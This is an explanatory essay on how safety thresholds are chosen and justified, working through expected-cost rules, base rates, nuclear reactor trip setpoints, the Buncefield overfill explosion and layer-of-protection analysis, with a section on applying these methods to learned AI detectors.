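# Setting and justifying safety thresholds for AI systems by what they protect

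## What a safety threshold is and what it has to protect

A safety threshold is the value or condition at which a system raises an alarm or acts to prevent harm. Smoke detectors, nuclear reactors, car brakes, hospital monitoring software and the filters companies run on chatbot conversations all have one. The choice of threshold determines which dangers the system catches and how often it responds when there is no danger.

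A factory might monitor a large ventilation fan with a sensor that measures how hard its bearing vibrates, using the reading in millimetres per second as the score. Suppose a healthy fan scores from 1 to 8, depending on its load, and a fan with a failing bearing scores from 5 to 14. A threshold of 5 catches every failing bearing but also flags many healthy fans. A threshold of 8 flags almost no healthy fans but leaves some failing bearings undetected. Either kind of fan can score between 5 and 8, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A false alarm is a harmless case that crosses the threshold, and a miss is a dangerous case that does not.

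The factory might set an alarm at 6, which alerts a technician to check the bearing, and a trip at 10, which cuts the motor automatically. Both thresholds protect something, called the protected asset, which may be the people near the fan, the fan itself, or the air supply. The harm limit is the state beyond which that asset suffers damage or nobody can vouch for its safety. Suppose the limit here is 15, because blades can break loose above that value. The margin is the distance between a threshold and the harm limit. The trip's margin is 5, which has to cover sensor error and the time the fan takes to run down.

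### Trading misses against false alarms

Two percentages describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. Lowering the threshold raises both. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with mammography. If radiologists call for further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, they might catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women, even though they are no better at reading images. Because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, the number of extra false alarms for each extra cancer caught is much higher than these percentages suggest.

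Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Changing the threshold moves a system along its curve, and only better evidence raises the curve. For example, Swets and colleagues report that general radiologists caught 80% of cancers instead of 67%, at the same false-alarm rate of 20%, when they rated a checklist of image features and then saw a statistical estimate. No such aid removes the trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, writes that in airline passenger screening, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

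When nobody sets a threshold, each person uses their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

### Weighing the two errors

Which point on the curve is best depends on what each error costs. Write p for the probability that a case is dangerous, C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_FN for the cost of a miss (a "false negative"). Acting is a mistake if the case is harmless, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake if the case is dangerous, so it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting costs no more than doing nothing when

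(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act once the probability of danger reaches 1%, even though 99 of every 100 cases exactly at that threshold are harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for machine learning and gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) had already derived a related rule for medicine, with two probability thresholds to help a doctor choose among withholding treatment, testing, and treating without a test.

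The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. In Elkan's full version, correct decisions also have costs, and C_FN becomes the extra cost of a miss over a correct alarm. If a trip comes too late to save the bearing but still saves the motor, C_FN includes only the cost of the motor, because the bearing is lost either way.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is also the default in a lot of software. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warn in their documentation that this default is most likely not the best one for the task. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* that judging a detector by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, also assumes that both errors are equally bad. In criminal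 sentencing, this would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. The researchers also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

A simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, gives an idea of how much can hang on the threshold. Their subject is the staff who sort through alerts about possible network intrusions. They set the cost of a missed attack at 10 and of a false alarm at 1, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9.1%. On a public set of network traffic, one of their two models missed 27,400 attacks at a threshold of 50% and 77 at the new one, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The total cost fell from 286,034 to 18,777. The threshold can't take all the credit,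 because Chowdhury and Tanvir also recalibrated the model's probabilities between the two runs, and no human analyst took part. (They added a rule for escalating uncertain alerts as well, but it covered only probabilities between 45% and 55%, which the lower threshold had already caught.)

A system may also be able to hand a case to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) applies this option to predicting heart failure. The software clears patients whose predicted risk is below 5%, sends those between 5% and 80% to manual review, and classifies those at 80% or above as positive without review. These cutoffs follow from assuming that a miss is 20 times as bad as a review, that a false alarm is five times as bad as a review, and, optimistically, that reviewers never err.

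In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to donated kidneys, which deteriorate while coordinators offer them down a waiting list. They treat a needless departure from the list as half as bad as a discarded kidney, so departing becomes worthwhile once the chance that the early offers will fail reaches one third. Their software decides only when its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of that threshold, and it refers the remaining 6.5% of kidneys to a person or a more complex model.

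### What the rule requires

The rule compares a cost ratio with a probability, so the detector's score has to work as a probability. A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often failures occur. Of all the shifts to which it gives a 2% chance of bearing failure, 2% end in failure. Flores and colleagues prove that for a calibrated model the threshold with the lowest cost is the cost ratio, provided that danger is as common in use as it was in training. This guarantee doesn't hold without calibration. If the fan's software reports 0.5% on shifts where the true frequency is 2%, a 1% threshold lets all of those shifts pass, while the operators still believe they act on any risk above 1%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives poor calibration and overconfidence as reasons why fixed cost thresholds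 fail to guarantee error rates.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a detector with one fixed threshold needs a correct probability only at that threshold. Elsewhere, it only needs to place each case on the correct side. Elkan accordingly advises choosing the cutoff by testing different values on data when a model ranks cases well but gives exaggerated probabilities. Calibration across the whole range is useful when the costs of errors change, because operators can then work out where to move the threshold.

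To use the rule, someone also has to measure how bad a miss and a false alarm are on the same scale. The scale can be money, but Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Whatever the scale, somebody has to state how many needless shutdowns are as bad as one death. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts could rarely name an exact ratio but could often give plausible bounds. Bounds are enough to narrow the threshold. If a miss is between 20 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between about 4.8% and 0.5%.

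Both costs must also be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan points out a well-known teaching dataset that fails to do this. Its cost table assigns a bank a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. Yet the bank has the same cash after either refusal. The table counts lost profit as a cost when the bank refuses a customer who would have repaid, but leaves profit out when a loan is repaid. A factory can make the same mistake if it counts lost production as a cost of a shutdown but measures everything else from a day without production.

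The formula doesn't include who is harmed by each kind of error. The factory bears the loss from a needless stop, while a person standing under the fan bears the harm from a miss. A factory that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high, even though its calculation will look correct.

### When danger is rare

Suppose the fan's bearing fails in 1 of every 1,000 shifts, which is the base rate. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that it runs for 100,000 shifts.

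| | Failing bearing | Sound bearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 5,085 alarms, 90 are true. That share, about 1.8%, is the positive predictive value.

This detector is worth using if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99. Without it, the factory has 100 misses, which cost 9,900. With it, the factory has 10 misses and 4,995 false alarms, which cost 5,985 in total. If a miss costs only 20, the detector is worse than none, because the total is 5,195 with it and 2,000 without it. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't rule out a threshold by itself, but it does mean that a miss must be much worse than a false alarm for the detector to be worth using.

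Real base rates can be far lower. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a luggage scanner the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would produce five million false alarms for every real explosive. That implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that a threshold can't be set without base rates. The base rate enters the cost rule through p, the probability of danger. A vibration reading of 7 means a higher probability of failure in an old fan than in a new one, so a threshold on the raw reading has to change with the fan's age, while a threshold on a correct probability can stay the same. Elkan proves how to correct p when only the base rate changes. His correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds of danger by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old. For example, if a model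 trained where 1 case in 100 is dangerous gives a score of 10%, the corrected probability is about 1.1% where 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous.

The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. In practice, the thousandth may do more harm than the first, because people stop responding. Swets and colleagues describe officials wondering whether pilots will keep reacting quickly if only one cockpit warning in 20 is true. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners to be shut down because they badly distracted pilots and controllers.

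### The same reading, a different asset

If the fan is in a locked, empty plant room, stopping it for an inspection costs 1 unit and a breakdown costs 19 units in repairs. The threshold for stopping it is therefore a 1/20, or 5%, chance of failure, so a shift with a 1% chance can go ahead.

Suppose the same fan hangs over a walkway, where a breakdown has a one-in-ten chance of killing someone, and the operator counts a death as 200,000 units. The expected cost of a miss rises to 20,019 units and the threshold falls to about 0.005%. A 1% chance of failure is now 200 times the threshold, even though the sensor, the bearing and the reading are unchanged. In the table above, ten of the 94,915 shifts without an alarm still ended in failure. That is about 0.01%, or twice the new threshold, so the operator can't skip an inspection just because the detector raised no alarm. No threshold will fix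 this, and the operator has to inspect before every shift, buy a better detector, or move the walkway.

A threshold is easy to recalculate when it has to protect something new, but people forget to do it. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) notes that one trained model can serve users who weigh its errors differently if they change the cutoff after training. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and did not change them when doctors began using the same tests to diagnose people. A false alarm on donated blood wastes a pint, but a false alarm on a patient means further tests for an uninfected person, and in an insurance examination it can do lifelong damage. The same fixed threshold was also applied to groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone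 clinics. Swets and colleagues found no published rationale for any of the thresholds.

### Five kinds of justification

Designers often lack a probability they can trust, or cannot get agreement on how bad the possible outcomes would be, so they defend a threshold on other grounds. Five kinds of justification recur in practice, and a threshold may rest on more than one.

- Working back from a harm limit: the designer starts from the state in which damage begins, subtracts a margin for error and delay, and sets the threshold at what remains.
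- Dividing a failure budget: the designer takes the highest tolerable probability of a catastrophe, allots part of it to the detector, and picks a threshold that keeps the detector within its share.
- Comparing costs: the designer estimates the harm from a miss and from a false alarm and applies the expected-cost rule.
- Limiting alarm load: the designer works out how many alarms the staff can handle in an hour or a day and sets the threshold so that the system stays below that number.
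- Applying a written standard of danger: an organisation describes in words what counts as dangerous enough, and a person or a model judges whether a case fits the description.

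## Reactor trip settings

When a nuclear reactor trips, its protection system inserts control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. It does this when a reading such as power, pressure or temperature crosses a setpoint. Engineers find the setpoint by working back from a harm limit, which US regulations call the safety limit. One regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires plants to choose settings at which an automatic response will "correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded."

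The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces this regulation. Its Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01-2018, as one acceptable way to comply. Plants may use other methods if they can show that these also satisfy the regulation.

### From the safety limit to the setpoint

Safety limits protect the physical barriers that hold radioactive material in, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. Often no instrument can directly measure the quantity being limited. In pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, nothing measures the temperature of the fuel, so the trip has to respond to other measurements.

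Accident analysis links the analytical limit to the safety limits, as an anonymous commenter explains in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021). Analysts assume that protective action starts when a measurable variable reaches a given value and that it takes a certain time to work. They then calculate the most extreme conditions the plant would reach. If these stay within the safety limits, the assumed starting value can serve as the analytical limit. This limit already allows for delays, such as the time the control rods take to move.

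The analytical limit and the safety limit therefore usually lie on different scales, such as percentage of full power and temperature. For the factory fan, the trip and the harm limit were both vibration levels, so the margin was a simple subtraction. In a reactor, subtraction applies only between the analytical limit and the trip setting.

Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), which the company wrote for a small reactor under an earlier edition of the standard, gives the remaining steps as equations. For a variable that rises towards danger, they are:

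limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − total uncertainty

nominal setpoint = limiting trip setpoint − extra margin

For a variable that is dangerous when low, such as coolant pressure, engineers add the allowance for instrument error instead of subtracting it. The limiting trip setpoint is the least cautious setting that still allows for instrument error. The nominal setpoint is the one technicians aim for when they calibrate the instrument. Engineers choose the extra margin between the two by judgement, to cover rounding and doubtful assumptions, but they must keep the nominal setpoint far enough from the normal operating range that ordinary fluctuations don't trip a healthy reactor.

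### Adding up the errors

An instrument set to trip at 106% of full power may trip when the reactor is actually at 105% or 107%. Engineers can't know the error on any particular occasion, so they estimate how large it is likely to be. Babcock & Wilcox lists temperature, humidity, radiation, earthquakes, the power supply, drift, and calibration equipment among the possible causes. For instruments in places that an accident would make hot or radioactive, the company uses the worst conditions that apply.

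The 2018 standard requires the estimate for each random, independent error to meet the 95/95 criterion, which means engineers must have 95% confidence that the estimated range contains at least 95% of the errors. They need a confidence level because they test only a sample. Suppose they test 59 instruments and take the largest error they find. The chance that all 59 errors fall among the smallest 95% of the population is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that their largest error is at least as big as 95% of all errors. Other methods need fewer tests if the errors follow a known distribution.

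When there isn't enough data for a statistical estimate, engineers must choose a bound, document their reasons for it, and treat it as a 95/95 value in the calculation. This makes the arithmetic possible, but a bound based on judgement is still less well supported than a measured one. A commenter on the NRC's draft pointed out that the standard doesn't extend this exception to drift or to the instrument's basic accuracy.

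Engineers combine different types of error in different ways. Independent random errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction at once, so engineers square them, add the squares, and take the square root. A bias always pushes the reading in the same direction, so they add it in full. If they don't know which direction that is, Babcock & Wilcox's method assumes the worse one. Random errors with a common cause may not cancel either, so the method adds them together before combining the sum with the others.

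Here is an invented example. The analytical limit is 110% of full power. An instrument has three independent random errors of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points, which come from conditions at the sensor, drift, and the accuracy of the instrument and its calibration. It also has a bias of 0.5 points, because it reads low in hot surroundings. The total uncertainty is

√(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.8²) + 0.5 ≈ 1.97 + 0.5 = 2.47,

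and the limiting trip setpoint is 110 − 2.47, or about 107.5%. Adding all four errors directly would give 3.8 points and a setpoint of 106.2%, which is closer to normal operation. Suppose the engineers also keep an extra margin of 1.5 points.

| Step | Value in the example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A fuel temperature | What the barrier can withstand |
| Analytical limit | 110% power | Accident analysis, including delays |
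| Limiting trip setpoint | 107.5% power | Instrument error |
| Nominal setpoint | 106% power | Extra margin |

A plant with more accurate instruments can leave less margin for measurement error. Another commenter on the NRC's draft lists more than 20 plants that gained permission to raise their power, by up to 1.7%, after measuring it with better flow meters. The commenter also says that the NRC refused a 2006 request from the LaSalle plant in Illinois to raise its cooling-water temperature limit from 100°F to 101.5°F. The plant planned to install better thermometers, but the NRC found that it hadn't shown them to be accurate enough. As the NRC replied, these cases concern operating limits rather than trip setpoints, but they give an idea of how much a point or two of uncertainty matters to a plant.

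### A dispute over half of 5%

In June 2014, the NRC published an earlier draft of the guide, also titled *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*. The draft drew more than 600 comments from 11 groups and individuals. One of the main complaints was about how often a single instrument may trip too late.

If a range contains 95% of errors and the errors are symmetrical, 2.5% lie beyond it on each side, and only one side is dangerous. Subtracting the whole range from the analytical limit therefore leaves a 2.5% chance that the instrument will trip too late. In *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141*, Hutchins (2014) objected for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's policy organisation, that methods the NRC had already approved allowed 5%. A 2.5% chance requires a setpoint 1.96 standard deviations (a measure of the errors' spread) below the analytical limit, while 5% requires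 only 1.645. In the example above, the industry's version would raise the limiting setpoint from 107.5% to about 107.8%.

GE Hitachi, which designs reactors, argued that the stricter version would barely improve the chance of tripping in time but could cause significantly more needless trips. In a reply drafted in about 2015, NRC staff wrote that 2.5% was not a new requirement, because the industry's own standard had long called for plants to subtract the full uncertainty. The agency never issued the reply, which has no regulatory standing, but later released it in the *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*.

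They also estimated what the difference would mean for a protection system with four instruments that trips the reactor when any two of them agree. Such a system acts too late only if at least three instruments are late. If each is late with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

That comes to about 1 in 16,300 when p is 2.5% and 1 in 2,080 when p is 5%. The second probability is about 7.85 times the first, which matches the staff's figure. The staff considered this increase too large for "casual acceptance".

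In practice, instruments can share a cause of error, such as a mistake in the calibration procedure. If all four always erred together, the ratio would be only two. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a change that is small for one instrument can be large for a system of independent ones.

The NRC abandoned the draft and waited for the new edition of the standard, which it endorsed in 2021. Paul Rebstock, the technical lead on the abandoned draft, filed a formal statement disagreeing with two aspects of its replacement. One commenter understood him to want a stricter requirement than 95/95. The NRC reviewed his statement and made no changes. It defended 95/95 by arguing that the criterion applies to each instrument separately and that plants have several instruments. The final guide mentions neither 2.5% nor 5%.

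### Drift and later checks

The most frequent abnormal occurrence that US plants reported between January 1972 and June 1973 was trip settings drifting outside their permitted limits, according to a commenter who cites an older edition of the guide.

The NRC's 2021 guide gives the example of an instrument whose manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of span (the range the instrument measures) every six months. The plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the instrument drifts steadily in one direction, the total over four periods is 1.0% of span. If the changes in each period are independent of each other, some of them cancel out, and the estimated total is √(4 × 0.25²), or 0.5%.

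Hutchins argued that plants should be free to use the square-root method, because scaling up drift from a short interval to a long one can produce unrealistically large estimates. The NRC staff replied that a drift of 1% per year is the same as 0.5% per six months, yet combining two six-month periods by the square-root method gives only 0.71% per year. The staff wanted plants to add drift linearly unless they could justify another approach. The square-root method is correct only if the changes are random, and establishing that takes repeated measurements of the same kind of instrument. The 2021 guide recounts the argument but does not specify which formula to use.

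Engineers use their estimate of drift to calculate the setpoint, and again to decide how far the setpoint may move by the next check. A large estimate isn't always the cautious one, because it also widens this permitted movement, called the as-found tolerance. In Babcock & Wilcox's method, the tolerance includes drift and the accuracy of the instrument and its calibration, but leaves out errors that only arise in an accident.

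In the invented example, the tolerance is √(1.0² + 0.8²), or about 1.3 points, so a technician should find the trip between 104.7% and 107.3%. If the engineers estimated drift at 0.5 points, the tolerance would shrink to about 0.9. An instrument that had moved by 1.2 points would pass with the wider tolerance but fail with the narrower one. Michael Carroll of Duke Energy warned in the industry's comments that excessive drift estimates tend to hide deteriorating instruments. The 2018 standard accordingly treats a larger estimate as the cautious choice for the setpoint and a smaller one as cautious for the check.

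The tolerance applies in both directions. If the technician finds the trip at 104%, the reactor would have tripped early, and nobody was in danger. But the instrument has still moved further than the analysis predicted, and it might move the other way next time. Under the NRC's guidance, plant staff must evaluate the instrument immediately, before returning it to service. The NRC staff wrote in 2015 that the fault may also lie in the analysis, since the tolerance sometimes rests on limited data and a good deal of judgement.

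These checks can also raise false alarms and miss real faults. Technicians rarely leave an instrument at exactly the nominal setpoint of 106%, because a small setting error is allowed. Suppose they leave it at 106.3% and later find it at 107.4%. It has moved by 1.1 points, which is acceptable, but it fails if they measure from the nominal setpoint, which is 1.4 points away. If they leave it at 105.7% and find it at 107.1%, it has moved by 1.4 points, which is too much, but it passes if they measure from the nominal setpoint, which is only 1.1 points away. The NRC staff estimated informally that measuring from the nominal setpoint would increase false detections by about 250% and reduce true detections by less than 10%.

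Digital equipment eliminates only some sources of drift. A 2015 version of the abandoned draft, also among the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, notes that a setpoint stored in software doesn't drift. The sensor that supplies the reading and the converter that turns its signal into numbers can still drift.

### Fixed setpoints in CANDU reactors

A setpoint can also become unsuitable when the reactor changes. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have detectors throughout the core to trip the reactor before dryout, when the fuel loses its film of liquid coolant and starts to overheat. As the cooling system ages, operators may have to reduce power to preserve their margin. This led to a debate over whether better statistics could justify higher setpoints.

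Laratta (2013), in *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error*, argues that the underlying problem is that the setpoints are fixed. Engineers calculate them in advance from simulated detector readings and add an allowance for possible simulation error. Since the plant has real readings all the time, he asks whether the aim is to protect "the simulated values or the reactor."

Laratta instead proposes continuously scaling each detector's setpoint by the ratio of its reading to the highest reading. Suppose the highest reading is 100, another detector reads 80, and the fixed setpoint for both is 120. Power would have to rise by 20% to trip the first detector and by 50% to trip the second. Under Laratta's scheme, the second detector's setpoint would be 96, so a 20% rise would trip both. More detectors could then respond to an accident, and the allowance for simulation error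 would disappear, though calibration error would remain.

But the scheme makes each setpoint depend on other detectors. If the first detector failed and read 150, the second one's setpoint would fall to 64, below its normal reading of 80, and it would trip even though there was no danger. Laratta says the circuit needs clamps, but his diagram leaves them out. A designer would have to show that the clamps prevent this kind of failure without bringing back the old problem. The paper is one engineer's proposal and doesn't establish that fixed setpoints are unsafe.

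### When the core outranks the engine

Extra caution can also do harm when it makes people or machines act too early. NuScale, another reactor company, objected to using 95/95 for the action points in emergency procedures because operators might intervene too soon. In 2015, the NRC staff agreed that a best estimate may suit some of these points better.

Emergency diesel generators power the pumps and other safety equipment when a plant loses its outside electricity supply. Like any large engine, a diesel has trips that stop it to protect it from damage, for example when its oil pressure is low or its cooling water is too hot. Stopping the engine during a routine test does little harm and may save an expensive machine, but stopping it during an accident may leave the core without cooling.

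Under the expected-cost rule, the threshold for stopping the generator's engine is much higher in an accident than in a test. Suppose a ruined engine counts as 1,000 units of harm and a needless stop during a test counts as 1. During a test, the engine should then stop once the probability of a real fault reaches about 0.1%. In an accident, suppose losing the generator's power counts as 100,000 units, so a needless stop does too. If the fault is real, the plant loses the power whether the engine stops or destroys itself, so stopping it prevents only the 1,000 units of harm from a ruined engine. The threshold rises to 100,000/101,000, or about 99%. It should be higher still if the damaged engine could have run for another hour, because stopping it would also lose that hour of cooling.

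This is the argument for bypassing many of the engine's protective trips during an accident. The oil-pressure reading means the same thing as it does in a test, but during an accident the priority is to protect the core rather than the engine.

### What carries over to a learned detector

The NRC describes the 2018 standard as "technology inclusive" and expects plants to account for every source of uncertainty, including those from digital equipment. The 2021 guide has no separate method for machine learning. When a commenter mentioned artificial intelligence in connection with cybersecurity, the NRC answered only that cybersecurity was outside the guide's scope.

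Much of the method would still suit a detector that learns from examples. Its designers can start from the harm limit, allow for the time a response takes, and write down the reason for every margin. They can also use the statistics behind 95/95. If a detector catches all of 59 dangerous cases, its designers can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 95%, provided the cases are a random sample of those that will occur in use. They can also investigate unexpected falls in the alarm rate as well as rises, since a rate that suddenly halves may mean that something in the detector's surroundings has changed.

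The subtraction is harder to transfer to AI systems. A pressure reading has a physical unit, and accident analysis can connect it to the state of the fuel, whereas a neural network's score of 0.8 has no unit. Calibration can turn the score into a probability of danger, but that probability does not measure distance from the harm limit, so the scale has no limit from which to subtract 2.47 points.

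A learned detector's errors may not be random either. It might work well on thousands of ordinary cases and fail on every case of an unfamiliar kind. Such an error behaves more like a bias, except that nobody knows its size or when it will appear. The square-root method would understate it. Redundancy may not help, because copies of one model that see the same input make the same mistake. Four instruments with independent errors and a 2.5% chance each of being late give a system that is late about 0.006% of the time. With four copies of one model, the figure stays at 2.5%.

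## Overfill alarms and trips on fuel tanks

Every fuel tank has an overfill level, the highest level the fuel can reach without spilling or damaging the tank. This is the harm limit for the tank's alarms and trips. The limit and the gauge reading are both in metres, so engineers can subtract a margin directly from the limit, which they couldn't do with a reactor's fuel temperature. Most of the margin allows for the rise in fuel level while people decide what to do and the valves close.

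### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority. The authority is made up of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which jointly enforce England's rules on major accident hazards.

Supervisors in the control room monitored the fuel level on a gauge with three alarms at increasing heights. An independent switch above these should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm. At 3:05 on Sunday morning the gauge stuck at a level below all three alarms while the tank kept filling. The switch failed too, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. The vapour exploded just after 6:01, by which time more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

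The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody. The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. Fuel and firefighting foam seeped into the groundwater. Courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. The supplier never explained this to the installers, who thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test for hidden faults, the unsecured lever could stay in or fall to a position that disabled the switch, so the test itself could introduce a hidden fault.

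The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had properly identified the cause. All three alarms depended on it, so they failed together. No ordinary allowance for gauge error would have helped, because the pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour. Two and a half hours at that rate adds about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity.

Comparing the gauge reading with the expected flow could have exposed the fault. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the gauge system could raise an alarm when a tank's level didn't move as intended. Staff had apparently not set up this function correctly for Tank 912 that night.

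The supervisors also had a habit of "working to alarms", which meant waiting for an alarm before acting. When storage space was short, they sometimes filled tanks past the second alarm and occasionally past the third. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which regulators, companies and unions wrote together after the explosion, warns against using the high-level alarm to control routine filling. An alarm should catch a failure to stop filling on time, which it can't do if the operator waits for it before stopping.

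### Working back from the overfill level

For a tank that is filling steadily, the highest acceptable alarm level is:

alarm level = overfill level − rate of rise × (time to notice + time to decide + time to close the valves) − gauge error

Suppose the fuel rises by 1 metre an hour, the operator needs 20 minutes to notice and decide, and the valves take 5 minutes to close. The fuel rises by 25/60 of a metre in that time, so the alarm must be at least 0.42 metres below the overfill level. An automatic trip needs only the 5 minutes for the valves, or about 0.08 metres. If the gauge may read 2 centimetres low, both margins grow by 2 centimetres. (Where there are several sources of error, engineers can combine them as they do for reactor instruments.)

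With these settings, an operator who used all 20 minutes would start closing the valves just as the trip acted. Engineers can avoid needless trips by measuring the alarm's margin from the trip instead of the overfill level. The alarm then sits about half a metre below the overfill level.

HSE gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises by up to 2.4 metres an hour. The trip takes two minutes to stop the flow, so it is set 0.08 metres below the top, at 19.92 metres. The alarm is set another 0.2 metres lower, at 19.72 metres, to allow five more minutes. In a second example, the tank has an internal floating roof that would hit a beam before any petrol spilled, so the overfill level drops to 19.5 metres and all the other levels drop with it.

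Five minutes isn't long for a person to notice an alarm, work out the cause and stop the flow. Allowing 25 minutes would put the alarm a metre below the trip and take up 500 cubic metres of the tank instead of 100. The extra 400 cubic metres is 4% of the tank's capacity, so a company short of space has a reason to assume that its operators are quick. HSE recommends walking through the task with the operators to find the minimum time, then adding more for uncertainty, hesitation and poor communication.

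Delay at Buncefield had several causes. Staff believed that slowing or stopping two of the three pipelines might bring a financial penalty. They also couldn't shut those pipelines down from the control room, and had to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on a neighbouring site. The display had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors didn't know that.

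The filling rate can also change. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. A margin that gives 25 minutes at the lower rate gives about 15 at the higher one. If the valves take 5 minutes to close, the operator has about 10 minutes instead of 20. This is why HSE uses the maximum filling rate in its examples.

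### Different targets for people, environment and equipment

The formula gives the level at which a trip must act, but not how reliable the trip has to be. Companies use a failure budget to set that. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires them to decide how much each system must reduce the risk. A common method is layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initial failure by the chance that each safeguard also fails. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, the task group set up after Buncefield suggested this method as a more consistent way to assess fuel tanks.

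In simplified form, the calculation for each initial failure is:

frequency of harm = frequency of the failure × chance that every safeguard fails × chance that an overflow then causes the harm

Analysts add up the results for all the initial failures and compare the total with a target. If the total without a trip is 500 times the target, the trip may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed.

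The targets depend on who or what would be harmed. In HSE's guidance, an accident that could kill between two and ten people is "broadly acceptable" if its frequency is below one in a million per year. If it could kill between 11 and 50, the figure is one in ten million. A separate table for the environment gives acceptable frequencies of one in a million per year for severe harm, such as polluting a watercourse for half a mile, and one in 10,000 for a major breach of emission limits. There is no national target for equipment or lost business, so companies set their own.

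A company may legally operate in a range above these figures if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The example below uses the stricter figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that once every two years someone at another site sends too much fuel to a tank. A separate alarm alerts the operator, who fails to stop the flow one time in ten. Without a trip, the tank would overflow 0.05 times a year. Suppose also that 1% of overflows would cause an explosion that kills two to ten people, and that 0.2% would escape the bund (the wall around the tank that holds spills) and pollute a stream. Every overflow damages equipment and wastes fuel, and the company accepts that loss once in 200 years.

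| Protected asset | Harm per year without a trip | Target per year | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 500 |
| Environment | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 |
| Equipment | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |

One trip protects all three, so it has to meet the strictest requirement, a risk reduction of 500. IEC 61511 sorts automatic safety systems into safety integrity levels, or SILs. SIL 1 covers risk reductions from 10 to 100 and SIL 2 from 100 to 1,000, so this tank needs a SIL 2 trip. A company that considered only its equipment would have bought a trip 50 times less reliable.

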